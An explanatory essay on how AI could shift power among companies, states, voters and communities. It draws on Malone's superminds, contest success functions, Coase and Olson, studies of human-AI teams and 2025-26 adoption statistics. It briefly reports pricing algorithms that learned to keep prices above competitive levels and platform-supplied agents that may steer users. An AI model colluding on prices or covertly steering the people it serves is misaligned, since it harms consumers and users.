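# How AI could shift power among states, companies, voters and communities

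## What is a supermind, and what do superminds compete for?

A supermind is "a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent". Thomas W. Malone, a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founding director of its Center for Collective Intelligence, gave this definition in 2018 in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Human-Computer ‘Superminds’ Are Redefining the Future of Work*, and built a theory around the term in a book the same year. The term belongs to the study of collective intelligence, which covers how groups of people solve problems together. Examples include companies, governments, scientific communities, the volunteers who edit Wikipedia and the global economy. Malone means the definition to be broad. Almost everything people have achieved, from developing written language to making a turkey sandwich, took a group.

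Superminds also have conflicting goals. A company may want to build where a neighbourhood wants quiet, or two countries may want the same market. Computers are already part of many of these groups. Artificial intelligence (AI) lets computers do more of the groups' thinking, so it may change which groups prevail.

### Five ways for a group to decide

Malone describes five forms of supermind, sorted by how they make decisions, in *Superminds at Work*, an interview in Asian Management Insights. The everyday examples below are illustrations.

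| Form | How the group decides | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Members delegate decisions to particular individuals | A shop where the manager draws up the rota |
| Democracy | Members vote | A sports club electing its treasurer |
| Market | The decision is the combination of many agreements between buyers and sellers | Rented flats in a town, where nobody sets the general level of rents |
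| Community | Members reach an informal consensus based on shared norms | Neighbours who keep the noise down after ten without any written rule |
| Ecosystem | No shared rule binds the members, and those with the most power get what they want | A playground with no teacher in sight, where the biggest child gets the swing |

Computers can take part in any of these. Malone treats Google's search engine as part of a hierarchy in which people have delegated the operational decisions to algorithms but still manage and train them. The forms also overlap, and Malone holds that most situations involve several at once. A company, for example, is a hierarchy internally, sells in a market and hires engineers who follow the norms of their profession.

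An ecosystem differs from the other four forms because its members have not agreed on a way of settling things. In the other four there is some cooperation, because members go along with such a method even when they dislike the result. For example, a losing candidate accepts the count, and a shop assistant works the Saturday shift. Malone describes the outcome in an ecosystem as the law of the jungle. Two countries at war are in an ecosystem, and so are a company and a government that have fallen out, unless both will accept a court ruling or the result of a vote. The other four forms therefore often meet in an ecosystem.

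If "power" just means getting what one wants, Malone's claim that the most powerful get what they want is true by definition. The idea needs a definition of power that leaves room to ask where power comes from.

### Who competes with whom

In an Asian Management Insights interview, Malone briefly describes countries competing with one another in economic markets, cultural spheres and wars, and corporations, governments, voters and communities coming into conflict within a society. These four groups map loosely onto the forms of supermind. Corporations and the administrative side of a government are hierarchies, voters make up a democracy, and communities are themselves one of the forms. A country contains all of them.

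He also said that computers can change the balance of power among superminds in ways that are "probably good" or "probably bad". His good example is the rapid spread of innovations through society. His bad example is the use in war of "killer robots", which specialists call autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Neither example determines who gains power. An innovation that spreads quickly may help a small firm catch up with a large one, or it may reach both and leave the gap unchanged.

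He described in more detail a less visible contest, between online communities and the advertising market. People gather in these communities to talk, and the platforms that host them earn their money from advertising. The platforms' filtering algorithms choose what each person sees, and their designers often tune them for advertising revenue rather than for users' experience. Some users end up addicted to their news feeds. In these cases the market gains at the community's expense, through software that most of the community's members never chose.

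In 1987, before the commercial internet, Malone and his co-authors predicted that electronic communication would move economic activity from hierarchies towards markets, so that firms would buy more of what they used to make. The Economist's 2018 interview with him, *Why collaborative thinking beats individual smarts*, described confirming evidence as "everywhere" but gave no figure for the shift.

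### A dispute over a data centre

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre, a large building full of the specialised computers that train and run AI systems, on farmland outside a small town. (The case is invented. Real ones have more parties and more lawyers.)

The company is a hierarchy. Its executives have handed the project to a site manager, who wants a permit, a very large electricity connection and an early opening date. Several markets are also involved, and the people in them have goals, although the markets themselves do not. The farmer wants a good price for the land, local builders want the contract, and the town's other electricity customers want their bills to stay the same. The town's voters form a democracy and act through an elected council, whose members want the tax revenue and hope to keep their seats. The council employs planners, a second hierarchy, to check the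 application against the zoning code. The neighbours are a community. They want dark skies and water in their wells, and they make decisions without voting. After a few conversations outside the school gate, everyone knows that nobody on the road will sell the company a strip of land for its cables.

Which of these groups prevails depends partly on which kind of supermind settles the dispute. If the council votes and the company accepts the result, a democracy has decided. If the company gives up and buys a site in the next county, a market has decided. If the company threatens to take its jobs elsewhere, the neighbours threaten a lawsuit they can barely afford, and state officials pressure the council, the parties are in an ecosystem, where no rule that everybody accepts settles the dispute. Much of the dispute may be over which of these will decide it, since each party prefers the one in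 which it is strong.

### Power, resources and intelligence

In a contest like this one, power is a supermind's ability to get the outcome it wants when others want a different one. The disagreement is the most important part of this definition. Building the data centre is evidence of somebody's power if two-thirds of the town oppose it, but not if the whole town wants it. The balance of power is how that ability is divided among the rivals at a given time.

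A supermind's resources, such as money, land, votes, soldiers and computer chips, are different from its power, which is what it can bring about with them against opposition. The company may be worth more than the county and still be unable to lawfully buy a vote on the council. That vote, in turn, gives the council little power over a company that is happy to build somewhere else. The same resource can be decisive in one dispute and useless in the next, so ranking superminds by wealth is only a rough guide to who will win.

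Intelligence is easier to confuse with power, because Malone's definition of it is close to that of power. He wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review that intelligence involves the ability to achieve goals. *Superminds* (Malone, 2018), a set of slides with the same title as the book, distinguishes specialised intelligence (achieving specific goals in a given environment) from general intelligence (achieving a wide range of goals in different environments). These definitions leave out the opponent. A team that designs a sound bridge has achieved a goal without anyone trying to stop it. Intelligence helps in a contest because it leads to better plans, but a chess master who starts without a queen and both rooks can find the best move every time and still lose to a decent amateur.

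Under this definition, power is visible only when parties want different things, so a supermind that changes what others want before any dispute begins appears to have used none. Malone's example of fake news that influences voters is such a case, because the voters still get what they vote for.

### Can a group have an IQ?

Malone's claim that groups have intelligence of their own rests partly on experiments. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), which Malone co-wrote, applied to groups a method that psychologists use on individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores, finds one common factor that typically accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in people's scores.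 IQ tests mainly measure that factor. The team wanted to know whether groups have one too.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. They tested each member's individual intelligence at the start. The groups then solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made joint moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Finally, every group played checkers against the same computer opponent. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people, a broader set of tasks and a final exercise in architectural design. The two studies involved 699 people in total.

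A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation between groups in the first study and 44% in the second, more than twice as much as the next factor in each. In the first study, a group's *c* score correlated with its result at checkers at 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the cleverest member's, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower when a few people dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher (0.23), which the researchers attributed largely to women's higher scores on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction predicted little.

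Later work has cast doubt on this finding. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies with 19 separate samples and found that Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor every time they tried, while every attempt by independent researchers failed in whole or in part. The pooled correlation between *c* and performance on a separate task was 0.26, half the original figure for checkers. The correlation for members' average IQ was 0.06, but that estimate came from only five samples. Three earlier and larger bodies of evidence on IQ and group performance, cited in the same review, average 0.28, so *c* may predict performance about as well as an ordinary IQ average does.

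It is also not settled that there is only one factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 students at an Australian university in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. The original team has since combined 22 of its own studies, covering 1,356 groups, and again found a single factor, which accounts for 44% of the variation. Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that this analysis left out published studies by others, most of which have conflicting results. The safest reading is that some small groups do work better together than others, partly because of how they talk to each other, but that nobody has yet shown this to be a general trait as well established as individual IQ.

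Even if *c* is real, a group with more of it is not necessarily more powerful. The experiments gave every group the same tasks and the same time, and in checkers the same opponent. That is the right way to measure intelligence, but no real contest is so equal. Even in checkers, a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about 27% of the variation in results. Graf-Drasch and others, in a review that Rowe and colleagues discuss, found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logical puzzles. When groups had to deal with conflict and mixed motives, as they do in struggles for power, the single factor split into several. The groups in these studies also had at most six members, so the results may not hold for a ministry. In the invented town, the neighbours might well out-think the site manager's team at every hearing and still lose because the company can afford to wait three years.

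### Do groups have minds at all?

A sceptic can object that only individuals think and want things, so saying that a company "wants" a permit is a loose way of talking about its executives. If power always belongs to particular people, talk of superminds may also hide who they are.

In an extract from his book that Quartz published in 2018, Malone argued that Apple, meaning its employees and the machines, buildings and other resources they use, is conscious in a sense "closer to being literally true than just metaphorical". He answered the objection that only the individuals are conscious by saying that none of Apple's actions could have happened without the rest of the group. He added that the same reasoning would imply that only your neurons are conscious, not your brain.

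The second reply is cleverer, and it shows that the objection, in this simple form, proves too much, but it doesn't establish that Apple has a mind. As far as anyone knows, neurons have no thoughts of their own, so no one inside a brain can be credited with its thinking. A company is full of people who think, so a sceptic can accept that brains are conscious and still credit Apple's staff with everything the company does. Malone has better support for his more modest claim that Apple responds to its surroundings, monitors itself, pursues goals and combines information to make decisions. He says he is speculating when he suggests that the company may have felt something like hunger in 1997, when it had about 90 days of cash left.

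In *Group agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a more careful position. They argue that companies, churches and states can be real agents, over and above the people who compose them, and that law and social science must take account of this. They draw on social choice theory, the formal study of how individual judgements combine into collective ones. Suppose three members of the town's planning committee agree to grant the permit only if there is enough water and enough grid capacity. The first thinks there is enough of both. The second thinks there is enough water but too little grid capacity, and the third thinks the reverse. A majority then believes there is enough water, and a majority believes there is enough grid capacity, yet two of the three would refuse the permit. If the committee wants its reasons to be consistent with its decision, it can't follow the majority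 on every question, and any procedure it adopts will sometimes commit it to a view that most of its members reject. So the committee's position is more than a tally of its members' opinions, and someone who wants to predict its next decision has to study the committee as well as its members.

Agency of this sort does not require feelings. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts that corporations, courts and even states are agents but tentatively argues that they have no conscious experience. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues in reply that he rejects group consciousness too quickly. The answer matters little for contests over power, because a state can raise an army without being conscious.

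The sceptic still has a good point about looser kinds of supermind, such as electorates and markets. A company has officers, a budget and a stated aim, so it's fairly easy to say what it wants. An electorate has a will only in the sense that a vote count produces one, and a market has none. In those cases "what the supermind wants" is shorthand for what most of its members, or the winning members, want, and it's worth asking which.

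### How far away did Malone think human-level AI was?

Malone developed these ideas when computers were much narrower than they are now. In May 2018, Baskin's *In ‘Superminds,’ an argument for calm about robots, artificial intelligence, and jobs* reported that Malone thought human-level AI was "probably many decades away". The most advanced programs each specialised in one task, such as recognising faces, playing *Jeopardy!* or driving cars, and any normal five-year-old had more general intelligence than all of them. Malone expected more from hyperconnectivity, his word for linking people and computers to one another on a massive scale.

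Malone's description of AI has become outdated faster than his forecast. In the Asian Management Insights interview, Malone himself remarked that ChatGPT could converse intelligently on an amazing range of topics. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation's "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" reported that the model scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard set-up on a test built from unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The best score in March had been below 1%. Forecasters still disagree widely about when general AI will arrive. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" gave 2050 as the median expert's year for AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. That would make Malone's forecast roughly right. In July 2026 the forecasting site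 Metaculus, which defines general AI differently, gave October 2032.

Malone wanted superminds to have "computers in the group", doing what they do better than people while people did the rest. In 2018 that left people a lot to do, because only they could take on almost any kind of task. Malone still expects people to set the goals and judge the results. But machines are no longer confined to one speciality, so this is now a prediction about which tasks people will insist on keeping.

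## What decides which supermind wins, and how could AI change it?

Economists use one short formula to describe many kinds of contest in which each side's success depends on the resources it commits compared with its rival. Gordon Tullock introduced the formula to study rent-seeking, the effort people put into winning favours such as licences and subsidies. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that battles, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalries have the same structure.

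### The contest formula

For two sides, the formula is

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here x is the resources one side commits to the contest, y is the resources its rival commits, and p is the first side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize if the prize can be split. The exponent m sets how strongly a lead in resources raises the chance of winning. Hirshleifer called it the "mass effect parameter", while Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, mention the plainer term "decisiveness".

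Suppose one side commits 60 units and the other 40. At m = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources, so the stronger side wins 60% of the time. It wins 69% of the time at m = 2 and 88% at m = 5. As m grows without limit, the larger side becomes certain to win, as Frederick Lanchester's classic equations of combat assume. When m is below 1, extra resources count for less and less, and at m = 0.5 the stronger side wins only 55% of the time. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* calls contests "rich-rewarding" when m is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" when it is below 1.

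Nobody can observe m directly, so researchers must argue for a value or infer one from past results. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends m = 1 for competition in markets and for spending on cybersecurity, where the side that spends less still gets something. Hirshleifer thought that in battle a side gains enormously by growing from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger.

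The table starts from 60 against 40 and shows the weaker side's chance of winning after AI has changed the resources in various ways.

| Effect of AI | Resources | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 against 40 | 40% | 31% | 12% |
| Doubles both sides | 120 against 80 | 40% | 31% | 12% |
| Gives each side 40 more units | 100 against 80 | 44% | 39% | 25% |
| Doubles only the weaker side | 60 against 80 | 57% | 64% | 81% |
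| Doubles only the stronger side | 120 against 40 | 25% | 10% | under 1% |

AI that doubles both sides' strength doesn't change either side's chance of winning, because that depends only on the ratio between them. AI that doubles only the weaker side's strength gives it a 57% chance at m = 1 and 81% at m = 5, so the same technology matters far more in a decisive contest. The effect also depends on whether AI multiplies what people already have or gives everyone the same fixed amount. A free assistant that does a day's work for anyone who asks helps a neighbourhood group more than it helps a company with 500 lawyers.

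The result for doubling both sides depends on the choice of formula. Hirshleifer proposed a rival version in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

The number k plays the same role as m in the ratio version, and e is the constant 2.718. With k at 0.02, a side with 60 units against 40 again wins 60% of the time. But doubling both sides now widens the gap from 20 units to 40 and raises the stronger side's chance to 69%. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that the odds in this version stay the same when both sides add the same amount. Hirshleifer expected the ratio version to fit an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference version to fit contests with refuges, poor information and exhausted victors. So when everyone gets AI, the odds can stay the same in some contests and change in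 others.

The formula is a simplification, but it isn't arbitrary. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya report that economists have derived the family of functions it belongs to in four different ways, and use such functions to model contests from sport to armed conflict. x and y measure what each side commits, which may be much less than what it owns. A company worth billions might spend only $300,000 on a dispute with a town.

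### Four routes for AI

Most obviously, AI adds to a supermind's resources. It can write code, scan satellite images, and draft an objection for a residents' group that can't afford a lawyer.

How evenly AI spreads is a separate factor. In the table, the same doubling leaves the balance unchanged when both sides get it but reverses the result when only one does. Malone's hopeful example, the rapid spread of innovations, belongs under this factor. A late adopter may eventually catch up, but that helps little if the contest is already over.

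AI can also change decisiveness. Suppose shoppers used to wander round a town's bakeries, and a slightly better baker sold slightly more bread. If they all start asking an assistant for the best one, a slight lead can win nearly every customer. The bakers' ovens and skills haven't changed, but m has gone up. m could also go down, for instance if a cheap weapon can sink an expensive ship. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the formula that gives extra weight to the side in the better position, usually the defender. If that weight is 0.7 for a defender with 40 units and 0.3 for an attacker with 60, the defender wins 61% of the time at m = 1. AI that mainly helps attackers would shrink this advantage even if both sides had equal access to it.

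The fourth route is dependence, which the formula leaves out. It treats x and y as separate resources, but in many contests one side needs the other. An employer may have a thousand times the savings of its striking workers and still give in because nobody else can run the machines. If AI can run them, the workers lose that leverage even though neither side's savings have changed.

### Cheaper coordination: more markets or bigger firms?

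A supermind can commit only the resources it manages to gather and direct, which involves coordination costs. These are the time and money people spend finding one another, agreeing, and checking that everyone keeps the agreement. If AI cuts these costs, it may change which kinds of supermind do the world's work.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist, even though prices can coordinate production, because using the market has costs. Buyers must find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow orders within certain limits. But as a firm grows, its managers make more mistakes and find each extra task harder to organise. A firm should therefore stop growing when handling one more transaction internally would cost as much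 as carrying it out in the market or leaving it to another firm.

New technology can move that boundary either way. Coase noted that an invention like the telephone makes it cheaper both to run a firm and to use the market, so firms grow or shrink depending on which cost falls more.

Malone predicted early on that computers would cause a shift towards markets. *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986), a conference summary of a paper published in full the next year, separated production costs from coordination costs. Markets usually produce more cheaply, because a specialist supplier serves many buyers. Hierarchies usually coordinate more cheaply, because a manager doesn't have to compare suppliers or guard against being cheated. Suppose a firm can make a part for $100 plus $10 of coordination, or buy it for $88 plus $24 of coordination. Making it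 costs $110 and buying it costs $112, so the firm makes its own. If computers halve both coordination costs, making it costs $105 and buying it costs $100. Buying is now cheaper because it required more coordination, so halving that cost saves $12 on buying but only $5 on making.

They gave the example of airline bookings. After airlines introduced computerised reservation systems, the share of bookings made through travel agents rather than the airlines' own sales departments rose from 35% to 70%. They also foresaw "automated buyers' agents", software that would pick a flight based on a traveller's preferences on cost, departure time and window seats. They expected hierarchies to keep their advantage for products that are tailored to one customer and hard to describe.

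Such agents now exist, though they are imperfect. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could very cheaply do tasks such as working out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. They expect firms to reconsider what to make and what to buy. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies the argument to companies that sell AI products for a single profession such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the whole bundle because assembling the pieces themselves was too much trouble. If an agent does the assembling, these companies can charge only for the parts that remain hard to assemble.

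Other work suggests limits to this unbundling. *The Headless Firm* (2026) expects firms to shrink unevenly, because governance requirements and the cost of moving a company's core records elsewhere hold some activities together. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that somebody has to defend and be accountable for an AI-supported decision. A bank can buy a credit assessment from a chain of six agents, but the bank itself would have to defend the decision if a rejected customer sued.

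Hadfield and Koh (2025) predict the opposite in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They argue that human nature limits how large firms can grow, because people communicate slowly and sometimes shirk. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and their designers can try to make them willing to work. A firm's agents may also improve as they generate data on the job, and the firm can copy each improvement to all of them. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs shift an economy quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

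These arguments are theoretical. As with Coase's telephone, the choice between them depends on whether AI cuts the cost of managing work inside a company more than the cost of buying it on the market, and nobody has yet measured that. Both could be partly right, since a company might employ far fewer people, buy in most of its routine work and still sell in ten more industries than before.

Who owns an AI agent probably matters as much as its price. For example, United's first reservation system let travel agents book only United flights, while American's included every airline but listed American first. Both companies removed the bias only after rival airlines and the federal regulator forced them to. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, foresee the same problem with what they call "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors and may program to steer them.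 Shoppers can avoid the steering by bringing an independent agent, but the platform may slow that agent down or shut it out. Easier coordination can also help sellers against buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and real-world evidence from German petrol stations.

### Why small groups often beat large ones

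Mancur Olson, an American economist, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that having more members often doesn't help a group win a contest. When a group wins something that all its members enjoy, those who did nothing enjoy it too, so each member has a reason to let the others do the work. In a small group with large stakes, one member may gain enough to do all the work alone, but in a large group with small stakes, no one gains enough to do that.

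In the invented town, the data-centre company might ask for an electricity discount that would add $20 a year to each of 10,000 households' bills. The company would gain $200,000 a year, and the households together would lose the same amount. The company would gladly pay a lobbyist $50,000 to get the discount. A resident who gives up an evening to object might raise the households' chance of winning by one in a thousand, which is worth two cents a year to that resident.

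Large groups do organise. Olson argued that they either compel people to join or offer "selective incentives", benefits that only members receive. The American Medical Association, for example, offered doctors its journals and help with malpractice suits. Critics think he underrated the advantages of size. Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver argued in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993) that a larger group is more likely to contain a few people with enough money and enthusiasm to do the work for everyone. People also take part because they are angry or because their friends are taking part.

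Unequal stakes can lead the side with less to gain to commit nothing at all. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, which uses the difference version of the formula, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side commits about 66 units, and the second side's best response is to commit nothing and accept the 7% share it gets anyway.

AI weakens part of Olson's argument. An assistant can read the agenda, notice the discount, draft the objection and find the other households, reducing an evening's work to a minute, so some people who care only a little will now act. But the benefit of acting is still two cents, and a minute of most people's attention is worth more than that, so they will still be tempted to leave it to others.

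Agents that can make binding conditional promises would reduce that temptation. A household could instruct its agent to pay $5 towards a lawyer if and only if 4,000 other households do the same. A household that held back would then benefit from the others' money only if enough others had signed up without it. Campaigners can already collect such pledges by hand, but it is laborious. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a situation where each side does better by cheating.

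The large group still faces two obstacles, because its opponents have AI as well and an objection that takes no effort to send may count for little. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring. When AI makes it easy to send tailored application letters, employers receive many more of them and find it harder to pick the right person. A councillor who gets 3,000 polished emails in a night may reasonably wonder how many residents wrote them. On balance, AI should help a large group most when it had committed almost nothing before, since under the ratio formula even a small effort is far better than none.

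### The parable of the tribes

Groups that obey no common authority face a different problem from Olson's, which arises inside a group. In *The Parable of the Tribes*, the American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984) imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. All want peace except one, which wants to expand. That tribe may destroy a neighbour, or conquer it and remake it to serve the conquerors. Another tribe may flee to poorer land and leave its old home to the aggressor. Another may defend itself successfully, but only by copying whatever made the aggressor strong. In each case, the aggressor's way of life, or something like it, spreads.

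Schmookler argues more broadly that this process has shaped civilisation. Central government, metal weapons and intensive farming spread partly because societies without them tended to disappear, not only because people liked living that way. He adds that selection is slow, so weak societies may survive for centuries beside strong ones, and he denies that power explains everything in social life.

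A ministry or company may hand decisions to AI despite its doubts because a rival has done so. On this argument, one ambitious rival is enough to create that pressure, so the good intentions of most of the others don't help much.

There are several reasons to doubt that the trap is as tight as Schmookler suggests. In Hirshleifer's model, it depends on how arms affect each side's share of a prize. Suppose two unarmed tribes share a prize equally. Under the ratio formula, a tribe that arms itself with a single spear takes the whole prize, so somebody always arms. Under the difference formula, one spear brings only a slightly larger share. With a prize worth 100 and k at 0.04, the first unit of arms gains no more than it costs and each later unit gains less, so both tribes stay unarmed. With a larger prize or a higher k, staying unarmed is no longer stable. Hirshleifer's conditions for the difference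 formula were refuges, imperfect information and tired victors. AI could plausibly erode all three, with sensors that find people in hiding and machines that don't tire. This is an inference from his model, and he did not consider AI.

The tribes in the story also face the aggressor one at a time. In their review of economic models, Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups generally makes conflict less severe, even when the allies must later quarrel over the spoils. The political scientist Alexander Wendt objected more broadly to this style of reasoning in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992). He argued that the lack of a common authority does not by itself force states into a struggle for power, because how they treat one another depends on what they have learned to expect. Canada, for example, does not arm itself to match the United States. Schmookler dates the struggle for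 power to the rise of farming, but Lawrence Keeley argued in *War Before Civilization* (1996) that war was common and deadly among much earlier societies.

The pressure the parable describes is therefore strongest where the loser loses everything, defence is difficult and nobody can form an alliance in time. Where those conditions are missing, a cautious supermind can survive even if it is slower than its rivals.

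### Does adding AI make a group more capable?

A group that copies its rival's use of AI gains only if the AI makes it better at something. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Malone, examines whether it does. The paper combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one.

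On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI was better, combining them produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

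Results also varied by task. Combinations lost 0.27 on decision tasks and gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. The gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero and came from only about a tenth of the comparisons.

Later experiments point the same way. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble were randomly assigned to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI did 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better, and pairs with AI 0.39 better. AI helped individuals at least as much as a colleague did, and adding a colleague to someone with AI barely improved the average result. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas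 that ranked in the top tenth. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) in which AI alone did better than every mixture of AI and people.

In a contest, the right comparison depends on the rival. Against an opponent with no AI, the relevant figure is the gain of 0.64, which nearly any group should want. But a group that keeps people in the decision may be weaker than a rival that lets AI decide alone on tasks the AI does better. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) of a chain in which each member may correct earlier mistakes or introduce new ones. The final position in the chain should go to whoever corrects the most mistakes for each new one they introduce. Hadfield and Koh think this is probably still a person, but not inevitably.

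All of these experiments used systems weaker than today's, so AI presumably now does better alone on more tasks. But the experiments mostly tested individuals and pairs on short tasks with a measurable result, and nobody was trying to defeat them. Researchers can check whether an AI correctly spotted a fake hotel review, but there is no agreed answer to whether a data centre should be built beside a town, so it is much harder to say that the AI was right and the people who overruled it were wrong.

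## Does the rapid spread of AI help the weaker side?

Malone's hopeful example was the rapid spread of innovations. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has spread fast enough to test it. But AI that reaches both sides can leave the balance between them unchanged, so user counts are little help in judging power unless they separate the stronger side from the weaker one.

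### How many people use AI?

Microsoft publishes one of the widest regular comparisons of AI use across countries, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The company starts with anonymised data sent back by its software, then adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population (*Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026).

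The world AI adoption rate was 18.8% for April to June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%. TVN24's *Co trzeci Polak korzysta z AI. Polska zrównała się z Niemcami* gives 33.0% for the United States, 17.5% for China and 9.9% for Russia. The United States ranked only 21st, so leading in the technology does not guarantee wide use.

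The table compares the Global North (wealthy industrialised countries) with the Global South (developing countries). The last column is calculated from Microsoft's figures.

| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
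| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide in AI use between the global North and South is widening in percentage points, the measure on which Microsoft's description of a widening divide holds. The ratio has hardly changed, because the share of people using AI grew by about a quarter in both groups. Whether the South is falling behind depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters in a given contest. The figures also imply that about two-thirds of all users live in the South, because its population is much larger.

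ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft's measure of AI use leaves out some newer AI services, and that Microsoft expects a planned extension of the measure to raise China's figure in particular.

Google's data also show that richer countries use more AI, measured by conversations rather than people. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. A country with 1% more income per person had about 0.9% more use per person, and the fifth of countries with the lowest use accounted for only 2% of conversations. Several middle-income countries in Latin America and the Middle East were exceptions, with rates similar to Western Europe's.

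Surveys can make AI use in poorer countries look more widespread than it is. Euronews (2025) reported a survey of more than 14,000 people in 14 countries in which young adults in India, Brazil and South Africa were ahead of those in Germany, France and Italy. In Nigeria, an Ipsos poll for Google found that 88% of respondents had used an AI chatbot, yet Microsoft ranked the country 106th in the world for AI adoption (TechDigest, *Nigeria ranks 106th globally in AI adoption*). The main reason is probably that Ipsos interviewed people online, which left out everyone without an internet connection.

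Internet access also accounts for a good part of the gap in AI use between North and South. Microsoft estimates that 90.1% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing the early-2026 usage rates by these figures suggests that about 31% of people online in the North used AI, compared with 23% in the South. This reduces the North's usage rate from 1.8 times the South's to 1.3 times. The calculation is rough because the internet figures cover all ages.

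### Large firms are ahead of small ones

The OECD (2026), an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, found that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025. The share was 52% among firms with at least 250 employees (IT-Online, *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*, 2026). The gap in AI use between these firms and those with fewer than 50 employees grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025 (Nairametrics, *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge*, 2026).

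In 2025, large firms were 160% more likely than the average firm to use AI, and the OECD projects that they will still be nearly 80% more likely by 2030. If the projection is right, small firms will catch up considerably in relative terms.

In poorer countries, formal businesses have adopted AI faster than the population figures suggest. Nairametrics cites World Bank research showing that about 40% of Nigeria's formal firms used AI in 2025, up from less than 5% in 2022 and level with the United States. The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports on a survey of firms in emerging markets, in which about half of those in Latin America and emerging Europe used AI. Rates were lowest in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East. Both results are weak evidence about street traders and other informal businesses, which employ most workers in many of these countries.

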